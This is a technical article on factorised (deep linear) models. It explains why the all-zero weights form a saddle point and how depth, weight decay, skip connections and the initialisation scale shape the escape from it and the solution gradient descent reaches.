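# Why the Origin Is a Saddle Point for Factorised Linear Models, and How the Scale of Initialisation Decides What Gradient Descent Finds

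## Linear models written as products of weights

A factorised linear model, also called a deep linear network, is a linear map written as a product of several weight matrices instead of a single one. The product can't represent any map that a single matrix couldn't, but gradient-based training behaves very differently on the two forms. In the product form, the point where all weights equal zero is a saddle: the gradient is zero there, but the loss still falls in some directions. The distance between that point and the initial weights largely determines which solution training finds. Machine learning theorists study these models because they can often solve the training equations exactly, which is rarely possible for the neural networks used in practice.

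### One map, two ways to train it

Linear regression predicts an output y from an input x with a matrix A, as y ≈ Ax. Put the m training inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and the outputs as the columns of Y. Least squares then looks for the A that minimises

C(A) = (1/2m) ‖AX − Y‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all entries. This loss is convex, which means bowl-shaped: any downhill path leads to its lowest value. It becomes simpler still for whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and of unit size. As Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, work out, C(A) then equals ½‖A − M‖² plus a constant, with M = YX^T/m. M is the target map, and training only has to move A to M.

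Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇C, the list of slopes of the loss C with respect to every trainable number in θ, and takes a small step against it, replacing θ with θ − η∇C, where η is the step size. Suppose a single number a has loss ½(a − 1)² and starts at 0, with η = 0.1. The first step gives 0.1, the second gives 0.19, and further steps approach 1. As the step size shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇C. In the example, a(t) = 1 − e^(−t), which is 0.181 at t = 0.2, close to the 0.19 reached after two steps. Most theorems on factorised models concern gradient flow because differential equations are easier to handle. Cohen and Razin note that many of these theorems carry over to steps of finite size.

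We now write A as a product of L factors, A = W_L ⋯ W_1, and train the factors. We call L the depth and the product A the end-to-end map. The loss is still C, evaluated at the product, C(W_L ⋯ W_1). When L = 1, this is ordinary regression.

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) show in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* that the product can represent exactly those matrices whose rank is at most the smallest width in the chain. Rank is the number of independent directions in a map's output, and a layer's width is the length of the vector it passes on. For example, a chain that maps ten inputs to three intermediate values and then to ten outputs can represent only maps of rank three or less. If every inner layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, the chain can represent every linear map. Much of the theory assumes such widths, so that any preference for low rank must come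 from training rather than the architecture.

The model can then represent the same functions as plain regression, but it trains along a different path because of the chain rule. With two factors, A = W_2 W_1, the gradient for W_1 is W_2^T ∇C(A) and the gradient for W_2 is ∇C(A) W_1^T. Each factor multiplies the other's gradient, so when both are small, both gradients are small, even if the map is far from correct.

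Factoring changes training even when the model is a single number. Let a = uv with u = v, and let the target be 1. Training a directly moves it at speed 1 − a, while training u and v moves it at speed 2a(1 − a). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the second equation in closed form in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. At a = 0.01 the direct speed is 0.99 and the factored speed is about 0.02. The two are equal at a = 0.5, and at a = 0.9 factored training is faster, at 0.18 against 0.1. Starting near zero, direct training therefore begins fast and slows down, while factored training follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling out. The loss is also not convex in u and v, because the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly but their midpoint (0, 0) does not.

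In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) replaced the weight vector w of a linear regression with the product of a vector w_1 and a scalar w_2. To first order in η, a step of gradient descent on w_1 and w_2 moves the product w against its usual gradient with step size η w_2², which changes during training, and also moves it along w itself. Because w starts near zero, it is a weighted sum of past gradients, so the movement along w acts like momentum. They found that this can speed up training considerably for losses that raise the error to a power above two. For squared error, the loss in most of what follows, Saxe and colleagues had concluded that depth slows training slightly. Arora and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, no penalty added to C(A) can reproduce the path of the product.

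Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, listed the two usual objections to such models, that linear units compute only linear functions and that several layers of them collapse into one. They studied linear networks anyway, because simulations of nonlinear networks suggested that gradient descent rarely gets stuck in bad local minima and nobody had an analytical result to support this. They proved that linear networks with one hidden layer have no such minima. About 25 years later, Saxe and colleagues supplied a second reason to study linear networks. Theirs went through long plateaus and sudden drops in error, much as nonlinear ones do, and their formulas tracked a nonlinear network reasonably well on the same task, though they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. The case for studying these models has lasted, and Simon, Kunin and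 colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, put deep linear networks first among their solvable settings.

### Three families of factorised models

The fully connected linear network is the product W_L ⋯ W_1 above, with no restriction on the entries of the factors.

The symmetric factorisation uses one matrix twice, X = U U^T. If U is the column (1, 2), X has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Such an X is always positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. If U is square, the factorisation imposes no limit on rank. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) made this form a standard object of study, and it covers general matrices by placing them in the off-diagonal block of a larger symmetric one. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to X. Gradient flow on X directly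 follows dX/dt = −G, while gradient flow on U gives, up to a constant, dX/dt = −(GX + XG). Because G is multiplied by X in both terms, X barely grows in directions where it is still tiny.

A diagonal network is a linear regression in which each coefficient β_1, …, β_d is its own product of weights, β_i = u_i v_i, or a product of L weights in the deeper version. Coordinates share no weights and interact only through the data. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) show in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that if u_i and v_i start with equal magnitude, they keep equal magnitude and never change sign, so one weight per coordinate is enough, with β_i = w_i². Because squares cannot be negative, the paper mostly uses the difference β_i = w_(+,i)² − w_(−,i)². With w_+ = (2, 1) and w_− = (1, 1), for example, β = (3, 0). If w_+ and w_− start equal and nonzero, the model starts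 as the zero function, but its weights are not at a saddle point. According to *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025), researchers have since used these networks to study step size, gradient noise, early stopping and other training choices.

### Singular values and four norms

A 2×2 matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the matrix's singular values. Any matrix A can be written as A = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + …, where v_i is an input direction, u_i is the output direction it maps to, and the singular value s_i ≥ 0 is the amount of stretch. The v_i are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u_i. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 has singular values 4 and 3, so its rank is two. The 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 1 has singular values 2 and 0, so its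 rank is one. A mode of a target map M is one of its singular directions together with the corresponding singular value.

Norms measure the size of a vector or matrix. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, so (3, 4) has ℓ1 norm 7 and ℓ2 norm 5. The nuclear norm of a matrix is the ℓ1 norm of its singular values, and the Frobenius norm is their ℓ2 norm. The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 4 has singular values 3 and 4, so its nuclear norm is 7 and its Frobenius norm is 5.

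The diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 0 also has Frobenius norm 5, but its nuclear norm is 5 instead of 7. Among matrices of equal Frobenius norm, the nuclear norm is smallest for those of rank one, just as among vectors of equal length the ℓ1 norm is smallest for those with a single non-zero entry. This is why a small ℓ1 norm is associated with sparse vectors and a small nuclear norm with low-rank matrices.

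### Problems with many exact fits

When the data determine a single best A, both forms of the model have the same solution, and they differ in how quickly and by what path training reaches it. When there are fewer measurements than unknowns, the problem is underdetermined, meaning that infinitely many solutions fit the data with zero error. The two forms can then reach different solutions.

Sparse regression is the vector case. Suppose there is a single data point, and fitting it exactly requires β_1 + 2β_2 = 2. The solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0, 1). Gradient descent on β itself, started at zero, must end at (0.4, 0.8), because every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2) and so β stays on the line through the origin in that direction. Gunasekar and colleagues give the general argument. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*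 (Vardi, 2022) states that, from any starting point, gradient descent on plain linear regression ends at the exact fit nearest to that point.

With the same data, loss and algorithm, we now set β_i = w_i² and start both weights at 0.01. Each coefficient then grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The gradient for β_2 is twice as large as for β_1, so log β_2 rises twice as fast as log β_1. Training stops near β = (0.01, 0.995), almost exactly at the sparse solution.

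Woodworth and colleagues report that when only r of d true coefficients are non-zero, the least-ℓ1 fit predicts well from on the order of r log d examples, while the least-ℓ2 fit needs on the order of d. With five non-zero coefficients among 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 46 examples compared with 10,000.

Matrix sensing is the same problem for matrices. The task is to recover an unknown matrix A from measurements b_i = ⟨B_i, A⟩, each a weighted sum of the entries of A with known weights B_i. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement reveals one entry. Suppose a 2×2 matrix has first row (1, 2) and second row (2, ?). Any value for the missing entry fits the data, and three reasonable definitions of simplicity give three different values.

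| Missing entry | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.12 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1 |

Gradient descent on the matrix entries themselves, started from zero, leaves the missing entry at 0 because that entry never appears in the loss. A symmetric factorisation U U^T cannot fit the data with a missing entry of 0 or 1, because either value gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue, which U U^T cannot have. An exact fit of this form needs a missing entry of at least 4. Among these fits, the one with 4 has both the least nuclear norm and the least rank.

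In larger problems they can coincide without that restriction. Finding the exact fit of lowest rank is NP-hard in general, so no efficient general method is known. Cohen and Razin describe a classical workaround: with enough measurements of a suitable kind, the fit of least nuclear norm is also the fit of lowest rank, and convex optimisation can find it. Three entries of a 2×2 matrix are far too few for this result to apply.

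Implicit bias, or implicit regularisation, is a training method's tendency to reach some exact fits rather than others without a penalty term in the loss. Ideally, Vardi writes, we would find a function R such that training always ends at the exact fit with the smallest R. For plain regression, R is the distance from the starting weights. For factorised models, R may not exist, and when it does, it depends on the form of the factorisation and the starting weights.

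### The scale of the start, and two meanings of α

To study the effect of initialisation, we can fix a starting direction for the weights, such as one random draw, and multiply all the weights by a number α, called the initialisation scale. A product of L factors then starts at α^L times its unscaled value, so with α = 0.01 the end-to-end map starts around 10^(−4) for two factors and 10^(−6) for three.

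Papers use α in different ways. Woodworth and colleagues multiply the weights by α. Gunasekar and colleagues multiply the starting product X by α, so their U starts at √α times a fixed matrix, and an α of 10^(−4) in their theorems corresponds to 10^(−2) in Woodworth's convention. Lénaïc Chizat and co-authors multiply the model's output instead. For the models here, multiplying the output by c has the same effect as multiplying the starting weights by c^(1/L), apart from a change in training speed. Simon and colleagues scaled the output of a two-layer nonlinear network in this way. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and regrouped during training (the rich regime). With α = 30, which corresponds to about 5.5 on the weights, they hardly moved (the lazy regime).

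The end-to-end map at the start of training doesn't determine the scale either. In the diagonal network with w_+ = w_−, this map starts at exactly zero for every α, but Vardi stresses that the solution training reaches still depends on α. From here on, α always multiplies the weights.

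## Why the origin is a saddle point

When a linear model is a product of two or more separately trained factors, the origin, where every weight is zero, is a saddle point if the cost C is convex and differentiable and the zero map does not minimise it.

### The proof

Let G = ∇C(0) be the gradient of the cost at the zero map. A convex cost has zero gradient only at its minima, so G is not zero when the zero map is not a minimum. For least squares, G = −YX^T/m, which equals −M when the inputs are whitened. The argument also covers other costs, such as logistic regression with labels y = ±1 and loss log(1 + e^(−y a·x)), where G is minus half the average of yx.

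Close to the zero map, C(A) equals C(0) + ⟨G, A⟩ plus an error that shrinks faster than A does. The inner product ⟨G, A⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds the results. Now fix directions V_1, …, V_L and set every factor to W_l = αV_l. The loss becomes

C(W_L ⋯ W_1) = C(0) + α^L ⟨G, V_L ⋯ V_1⟩ + terms smaller than α^L.

If L is at least 2, no term is proportional to α, so the slope at the origin is zero in every direction. Changing the sign of V_1 alone changes the sign of the inner product. If the inner product is not zero, the loss falls for one sign of V_1 and rises for the other as α increases from zero, so the origin is a saddle.

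Suitable directions always exist, even if each hidden layer has a single unit. Let s_1 be the largest singular value of G, with output direction u_1 and input direction v_1. Let V_1 map v_1 to the first hidden unit, let the inner factors copy that unit forward, and let V_L map it to u_1. The product of the factors is then u_1 v_1^T, and its inner product with G is s_1, so the loss is about C(0) + s_1 α^L. Flipping the sign of one factor changes the loss to about C(0) − s_1 α^L.

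A convex cost never drops below its tangent, so C(A) ≥ C(0) + ⟨G, A⟩ for every A, and along the rising direction the loss stays above C(0) at any distance. If the zero map minimises C, no choice of weights can bring the loss below C(0), so the origin is a global minimum. With a single factor, the leading term is α⟨G, V_1⟩, so the slope at the origin is nonzero and there is no saddle.

Trager and colleagues call a critical point (a point of zero gradient) spurious if it arises from the parameterisation rather than from the set of maps that the model can represent. When the widths don't restrict the rank, the origin is spurious because C has a nonzero gradient at the zero map.

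The sign flip works only if the factors can change independently. In the symmetric model U U^T, changing the sign of U leaves the product unchanged, and the leading term is the sum of u^T G u over the columns u of U. If the cost is ½‖U U^T − M‖² and every eigenvalue of M is positive, this sum is negative in every direction, so the origin is a local maximum. If M has low rank and no negative eigenvalues, the loss rises along directions that M maps to zero, and the origin is a saddle again. The diagonal network with β_i = w_(+,i)² − w_(−,i)² has a saddle at zero whenever G is not zero, because increasing w_(+,i) and increasing w_(−,i) push β_i in opposite directions.

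### One, two and three weights

Suppose the model is a single number and the target is 1. If that number is one weight a, the loss ½(1 − a)² has slope −1 at a = 0, so gradient descent started there moves away immediately.

With two weights, the loss is

½(1 − uv)² = ½ − uv + ½u²v².

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has zeros on its diagonal at the origin and −1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are −1, along the direction (1, 1), and +1, along (1, −1). At u = v = 0.1 the loss is 0.490, and at u = 0.1, v = −0.1 it is 0.510. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, work through the same example with a general target σ > 0 and find eigenvalues ±σ. They also find that gradient flow starting on the line u = v leaves the origin and ends at a perfect fit, while flow starting exactly on the line u = −v converges to the origin. Flow starting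 anywhere off that second line does not converge to the origin, because the sum u + v keeps its sign and ends at a non-zero value.

With three weights, the loss is

½(1 − uvw)² = ½ − uvw + ½u²v²w².

All second derivatives of the loss vanish at zero, and the lowest-order term that changes the loss is −uvw. Setting all three weights to a small positive t changes the loss from its value at zero by about −t³. If one of the weights is −t instead, the change is about +t³.

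| Number of weights | Slope at zero | Hessian eigenvalues at zero | Loss with every weight at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0 | −1, +1 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.499 |

The three-weight saddle has exactly zero curvature only at the origin. At u = v = w = t, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of about −2t. When all three weights are 0.01, the downward curvature is therefore about 0.02, compared with about 1 in the two-weight model. This difference determines how long training takes to leave the saddle.

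### The Hessian for two factors of any width

Take two factors with h hidden units. Let a_k be the weights into unit k, which form row k of W_1, and let b_k be the weights out of it, which form column k of W_2. The product is W_2 W_1 = Σ_k b_k a_k^T, so the leading term of the loss is

⟨G, W_2 W_1⟩ = Σ_k b_k^T G a_k.

The hidden units do not interact in this term, and each contributes the same quadratic form. For one unit, the Hessian sends the pair (a, b) to (G^T b, G a). Let v_i and u_i be singular vectors of G with singular value s_i, so that G v_i = s_i u_i and G^T u_i = s_i v_i. The Hessian sends (v_i, u_i) to (s_i v_i, s_i u_i), so this pair is an eigenvector with eigenvalue +s_i. It sends (v_i, −u_i) to (−s_i v_i, s_i u_i), so this pair is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −s_i.

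Each non-zero singular value s_i of G thus gives the eigenvalues s_i and −s_i, each repeated h times, once per hidden unit. All remaining eigenvalues are zero. For example, if M is the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 and the network has five hidden units, there are 20 weights, and the eigenvalues are 3, 1, −1 and −3, each occurring five times. Adding hidden units creates more directions of negative curvature but does not make the curvature more negative.

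The most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian at the origin is −s_1. For squared error with whitened inputs, G = −M, and a small step along a corresponding eigenvector adds a small multiple of the strongest mode of M to the end-to-end map. The loss at the origin therefore curves downward most sharply in the directions that add this mode.

### Strict and non-strict saddles

A saddle is strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and non-strict otherwise. *The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2024) gives the example of w_1³ + … + w_n³, which has a non-strict saddle at zero. The origin of a factorised model is a strict saddle when the number of factors, L, is two. It is non-strict when L is three or more, because the lowest-order non-constant term of the loss has degree L and so its second derivatives are zero at the origin.

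Second derivatives cannot distinguish a non-strict saddle from a minimum. Wendin and Altafini give the example of x⁴/4, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum. The origin of a deep linear network is a saddle and not a minimum because the term of order L in the Taylor expansion, ⟨G, W_L ⋯ W_1⟩, is not zero. Wendin and Altafini therefore go too far when they say that every term of the expansion is zero there, which is their reason for calling the origin the "most non-strict" critical point.

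The distinction matters for optimisation because, as Wendin and Altafini recall from others' proofs, gradient methods almost surely avoid strict saddles, but the same may not hold for non-strict ones. The negative curvature shrinks to zero as the weights approach the three-factor origin, whereas it hardly changes near a strict saddle. An algorithm that searches for negative curvature therefore has less and less to find as it nears the three-factor origin.

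### No bad minima, but many saddles

The origin is one of many critical points. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proves that, for any depth and any widths, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. This settled a conjecture that Baldi and Hornik had stated in 1989. The proof assumes squared error, outputs of no higher dimension than the inputs, full-rank data matrices, and distinct eigenvalues for a matrix built from the data.

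Kawaguchi also showed that all saddles are strict with two factors, but that with three or more, some have no negative Hessian eigenvalue. He showed that a saddle does have one if the product of all factors except the first and last has the largest rank that the hidden widths allow. This condition fails at the origin of a three-factor network, where that product is W_2 = 0. It holds automatically with two factors because there are no inner factors.

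A similar result holds for other costs, at least for minima. Achour and colleagues credit Thomas Laurent and James von Brecht with proving that all local minima are global for general convex losses, under conditions on the architecture. According to Wendin and Altafini, the cost must be differentiable and the hidden layers must be at least as wide as the input or the output.

Achour and colleagues completed the classification for squared error, under the same data assumptions as Kawaguchi. At any critical point, the end-to-end map contains each mode of the least-squares solution either at full strength or not at all. Suppose the inputs are whitened, the target has modes of strength 3, 2 and 1, and every layer has at least three units. Then there are eight possible sets of fitted modes, and each missing mode adds half the square of its strength to the loss.

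| Strengths of the fitted modes | Loss | Type with three or more factors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Strict or non-strict saddle |
| 1 | 6.5 | Strict saddle |
| 2 | 5 | Strict saddle |
| 2 and 1 | 4.5 | Strict saddle |
| 3 | 2.5 | Strict or non-strict saddle |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | Strict saddle |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | Strict or non-strict saddle |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0 | Global minimum |

If a network has fitted a weaker mode but missed a stronger one, turning the fitted direction towards the stronger mode always lowers the loss at second order, so the saddle is strict. At the other saddles, the network has fitted only the strongest r modes. This is the best possible fit of rank r, so the network can improve only by adding a mode. Gradient descent from a small initialisation can pass near several of these saddles in turn.

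Whether such a saddle is strict depends on the ranks of partial products. A new mode shows up in the second derivatives only if changing two layers is enough to add it, which requires the other layers to carry a direction beyond the r modes already in use. Achour and colleagues give an exact test. For each pair of layers, they take the product of the layers between the two and the product of the layers outside them, joined through the input–output correlation matrix. Both products have rank at least r. The saddle is strict if both ranks exceed r for some pair, and non-strict if at least one rank equals r for every pair.

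In the three-weight model, the product and the gradient are both zero at u = v = 0 and w = 1, just as they are at the origin. But with w = 1, the loss in u and v is the two-weight loss, whose Hessian has eigenvalues +1 and −1. This point is therefore a strict saddle, even though it has the same end-to-end map and the same loss as the non-strict saddle at the origin. At the origin, the remaining weight is zero for every pair of weights, so the Hessian is zero.

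For networks with two factors, the test directly gives Kawaguchi's result that all saddles are strict, because the product between the two layers is by convention the identity and the product outside them is the correlation matrix, which has full rank by assumption. Achour and colleagues report that Zhihui Zhu and co-authors reached the same conclusion with assumptions on the input data alone.

### How Adam leaves each kind of saddle

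To see how much strictness matters in training, Achour and colleagues trained linear networks with five factors, ten inputs, four outputs and hidden layers of width ten on 100 random input–output pairs. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. They started 10,000 runs near a strict saddle and 10,000 near a non-strict one. Both saddles held the two strongest modes, so they had the same end-to-end map and loss. Random perturbations moved each layer by about 10% of its norm.

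The escape epoch was the first epoch at which the loss had fallen by half the reduction that fitting the third mode would give. Adam left the strict saddles quickly. In most runs it took many more epochs to leave the non-strict ones, and the loss curve stayed flat for so long that training could appear to have finished.

These saddles have rank two, unlike the origin, but the missing modes grow from them in much the same way as they would from the origin. At the strict saddles, the three inner layers were identity matrices, so a new mode only had to grow in the first and last layers, as in a network with two factors. At the non-strict saddles, the inner layers carried only the two fitted modes, so a new mode had to grow from small weights in all five layers. The perturbations were proportional to the size of each layer, and the identity layers have √5 times the norm of the non-strict inner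 layers. The inner layers in the strict runs were therefore perturbed more, which may explain some of the gap in escape times.

### Starts that never leave

If the weights are exactly zero, training cannot move them, because the gradient for each factor contains the product of all the others, which is zero. The gradient from each training example is zero for the same reason, so the weights also stay at zero if examples are chosen at random or if the optimiser only rescales gradients.

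Gradient descent also cannot move from points away from the origin where two or more factors are zero, because every gradient there contains at least one zero factor. If exactly one factor is zero, its gradient involves only the other factors, so training can change it.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖² to the loss, which pulls every weight towards zero and adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. For two factors, the smallest eigenvalue at the origin becomes λ − s_1, where s_1 is the largest singular value of G, so the origin remains a strict saddle as long as λ < s_1.

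If λ ≥ s_1, the origin is a global minimum. Each hidden unit contributes b_k^T G a_k to the leading term. This contribution is at least −s_1 ‖a_k‖ ‖b_k‖, and therefore at least −(s_1/2)(‖a_k‖² + ‖b_k‖²). The penalty at least offsets it, and because the cost is convex, its remaining terms can't lower the loss. With two factors, weight decay therefore never creates a bad local minimum at the origin, which is either a saddle or a global minimum.

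*Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proves the corresponding result for networks with a single output, and allows random noise, such as dropout, in the hidden units. If the two layers have different decay strengths, the threshold is the geometric mean of the two strengths.

With three or more factors, the Hessian of the unpenalised loss is zero at the origin, so the penalised Hessian is λ times the identity. Any positive λ makes the origin a local minimum, whatever the data. Ziyin and colleagues proved this for a single output, and the expansion above extends it to any number of outputs. Kawaguchi's theorem that every local minimum is global therefore does not hold with weight decay.

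In the three-weight model with all weights equal to t, the penalised loss is ½(1 − t³)² + (3λ/2)t². When λ = 0.01, gradient descent returns t to zero if it starts below about 0.01, leaving a loss of 0.5. If t starts above that value, it converges to about 0.997, where the loss is about 0.015. With L equal weights and a signal of strength s, the boundary of the trap lies near t = (λ/s)^(1/(L−2)) when λ is small.

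Ziyin and colleagues approximated the radius of the region around zero from which training falls back, and found the same dependence on L, divided by the network's width. Common random initialisations start the weights at a size of about one over the square root of the width, so training on a task with a weak enough signal can begin inside this region. In their simulation of three-layer nonlinear networks of width 32, training got stuck at the trivial solution when the correlation between input and output was small, while linear regression did not.

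### Skip connections and unequal starts

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which turns the factor W_l into I + U_l. The end-to-end map becomes (I + U_L) ⋯ (I + U_1). If all the U_l are zero, this is the identity and every layer has the same gradient, ∇C(I). This gradient is nonzero unless the identity map already minimises the cost, so small weights no longer put the model near a saddle. The saddle still exists at U_l = −I for every layer, because skip connections in a linear network move the starting point without changing the landscape.

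Whether training avoids the saddle at the origin depends on the target. Take a chain of single weights with target −1, all starting at 1. The product has to become negative, but gradient flow shrinks all the weights together towards zero. Wu, Wang and Ma (2019), in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, note that the weights are still drawn to the origin if their starting values differ slightly. They cite a proof by Ohad Shamir that the number of steps gradient descent needs on such chains grows exponentially with depth, both from near-identity starts and from standard Xavier random initialisation. By contrast, gradient descent from an identity start provably converges in polynomial time if the target matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, or if the initial loss is small enough.

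Wu and colleagues propose zero-asymmetric initialisation, which sets the last factor to zero and all the others to the identity. The end-to-end map is zero, so the loss starts at the same value as at the origin. But only one factor is zero, so the gradient for the last layer is G and training makes progress immediately. In their two-weight example with target −1, gradient descent started at (0.999, 1.001) spends a long time near the saddle, while from (1, 0) it goes straight to a solution.

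Their proof for gradient flow rests on a conserved quantity. The matrix W_{l+1}^T W_{l+1} − W_l W_l^T never changes during training, for any two neighbouring layers, because both terms change at the same rate. Under the zero-asymmetric start, this matrix is zero for every pair except the last, where it equals −I. If P is the product of all factors except the last, it follows that

P P^T = (I + W_L^T W_L)^(L−1).

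All eigenvalues of the right-hand side are at least 1, so P cannot shrink the error in any direction as it passes back to the last layer. For the loss R = ½‖A − M‖², the squared norm of that layer's gradient is therefore at least 2R, so the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2t). This holds for any target matrix and any depth, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for gradient descent with finite steps, the number of steps needed grows at most with the cube of the depth. In their experiments it grew more slowly, roughly in proportion to the depth for random targets and to the square root of the depth when the target was minus the identity.

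Avoiding the saddle also changes early training. While the other factors are still close to the identity, the end-to-end map moves at a rate of about −∇C(A), as in ordinary regression from zero. All modes therefore start growing together, and each covers the same fraction of the distance to its target in the same time.

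## How long training takes to leave the origin, and in which direction

Weights that start at a small scale α leave the origin slowly at first. Gradient flow on the leading term of the loss, ⟨G, W_L ⋯ W_1⟩, describes this escape and has an exact solution for two factors. For squared error with whitened inputs, G = −M, and the mode strengths s_1 > s_2 > … of the target map set the speed of escape. For other costs, the singular values of G set it.

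### Two factors: exponential growth

With two factors, the flow near the origin is linear in the weights:

dW_1/dt = W_2^T M and dW_2/dt = M W_1^T.

Let a_i = W_1 v_i, the hidden layer's response to the input direction v_i, and let b_i = W_2^T u_i, the strength with which each hidden unit feeds the output direction u_i. Both are vectors with one entry per hidden unit. The two equations then split into a separate pair for each mode:

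da_i/dt = s_i b_i and db_i/dt = s_i a_i.

The sum a_i + b_i grows like exp(s_i t), and the difference a_i − b_i shrinks like exp(−s_i t). These rates are the Hessian eigenvalues −s_i and +s_i with their signs reversed, because gradient flow moves downhill. The end-to-end map contains mode i with strength a_i · b_i, which equals (‖a_i + b_i‖² − ‖a_i − b_i‖²)/4. A random start can make this strength negative, but it becomes positive as the sum grows and the difference shrinks, unless a_i + b_i starts at exactly zero.

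Weights that start at size α along the strongest mode grow as α exp(s_1 t), so they reach a size of about 1 after an escape time of about log(1/α)/s_1. The random draw changes the starting size by a constant factor, which shifts the escape time by a constant. Making α ten times smaller adds about 2.3/s_1.

By then the strongest mode has outgrown the others, and the factors are close to W_1 = c v_1^T and W_2 = u_1 c^T, with the same vector c in both. The hidden units all respond to the same input direction and feed the same output direction, differing only in strength, so the network behaves as if it had a single hidden unit.

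The early steps of gradient descent closely resemble power iteration, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by that matrix. If Z is the tall matrix with W_1^T stacked on top of W_2, a step of size η near the origin replaces Z with (I + ηH)Z, where H has M^T in its upper right block, M in its lower left block and zeros elsewhere. With η = 0.1 and modes of strength 1 and 0.5, each step multiplies the growing part of the first mode by 1.1 and that of the second by 1.05. After 48 steps the first has grown about 97-fold and the second about 10-fold.

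*Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021) proves that, in low-rank matrix reconstruction, power-method iterates closely approximate the first few steps of gradient descent from a small random start. An established technique for such problems, spectral initialisation, computes leading eigenvectors from the data and starts gradient descent there. Training from a small random start therefore performs a version of this computation without a separate step.

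### Three or more factors: a power law

Take a chain of L single weights that all have the same value u, and let the target be s. While the product u^L is far below s, every weight obeys

du/dt = s u^(L−1).

For L = 2 this gives u = α exp(st) again. For larger L, the relative growth rate is s u^(L−2), which is tiny as long as u is tiny. Dividing by u^(L−1) and integrating gives

1/u^(L−2) = 1/α^(L−2) − (L−2)st.

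The right-hand side reaches zero at t = α^(−(L−2))/((L−2)s), which is the escape time. The formula gives an infinite u at that time. In real training u levels off as the product nears s, but this hardly changes the escape time. At depth 3 with s = 1 and α = 0.01, the formula gives u = 0.5 at t = 98 and an infinite u at t = 100.

| Depth | Escape time for s = 1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
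| 2 | log(1/α) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 1/α | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1/(2α²) | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent needs about 50 steps in the quickest of these cases and about five million in the slowest. Part of the gap arises because multiplying more equally small weights gives a smaller product. But deeper networks still take longer to escape when the end-to-end map starts at the same size in every network. If it starts at 10^(−6), the escape times are 6.9, 100 and 500 for depths two, three and four.

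The power law also explains why the loss curve of a deep network looks flat and then drops suddenly. At depth 3 with α = 0.01, the weights take 50 units of time to double from 0.01 to 0.02. By t = 90 they have reached 0.1. Their product is then 0.001 and the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.499, so almost all of the visible drop happens in the last tenth of the escape.

### How far the weaker modes have grown by then

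Suppose each mode of the target has its own chain of weights, as it does when all the factors are diagonal, and every weight starts at α. We can then compute how large the weights in a weaker mode are when the strongest mode escapes.

At depth 2, the weaker mode has grown by a factor of exp(s_2 t) at t = log(1/α)/s_1, so its weights are α^(1 − s_2/s_1), or √α if s_2 is half of s_1. At depth 3, the formula for 1/u gives weights of α/(1 − s_2/s_1), which is 2α for a mode of half the strength. The weaker mode's weights have therefore doubled, while those of the strongest mode have grown a hundredfold or more. For L ≥ 3 factors, the weaker mode's weights are α(1 − s_2/s_1)^(−1/(L−2)).

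| Depth | Half strength, α = 0.01 | Half strength, α = 0.001 | 90% strength, α = 0.01 | 90% strength, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 0.032 | 0.0032 |

The effect of depth is clearest when two modes have nearly equal strength. At depth 2 and α = 0.01, the weights of a mode with 90% of the top strength have reached 0.63 when the strongest mode escapes, so the network learns the two almost together. Holding the weaker weights down to 0.1 would require α = 10^(−10) at depth 2, whereas α = 0.01 is enough at depth 3. Deeper networks can therefore separate such modes at practical starting scales.

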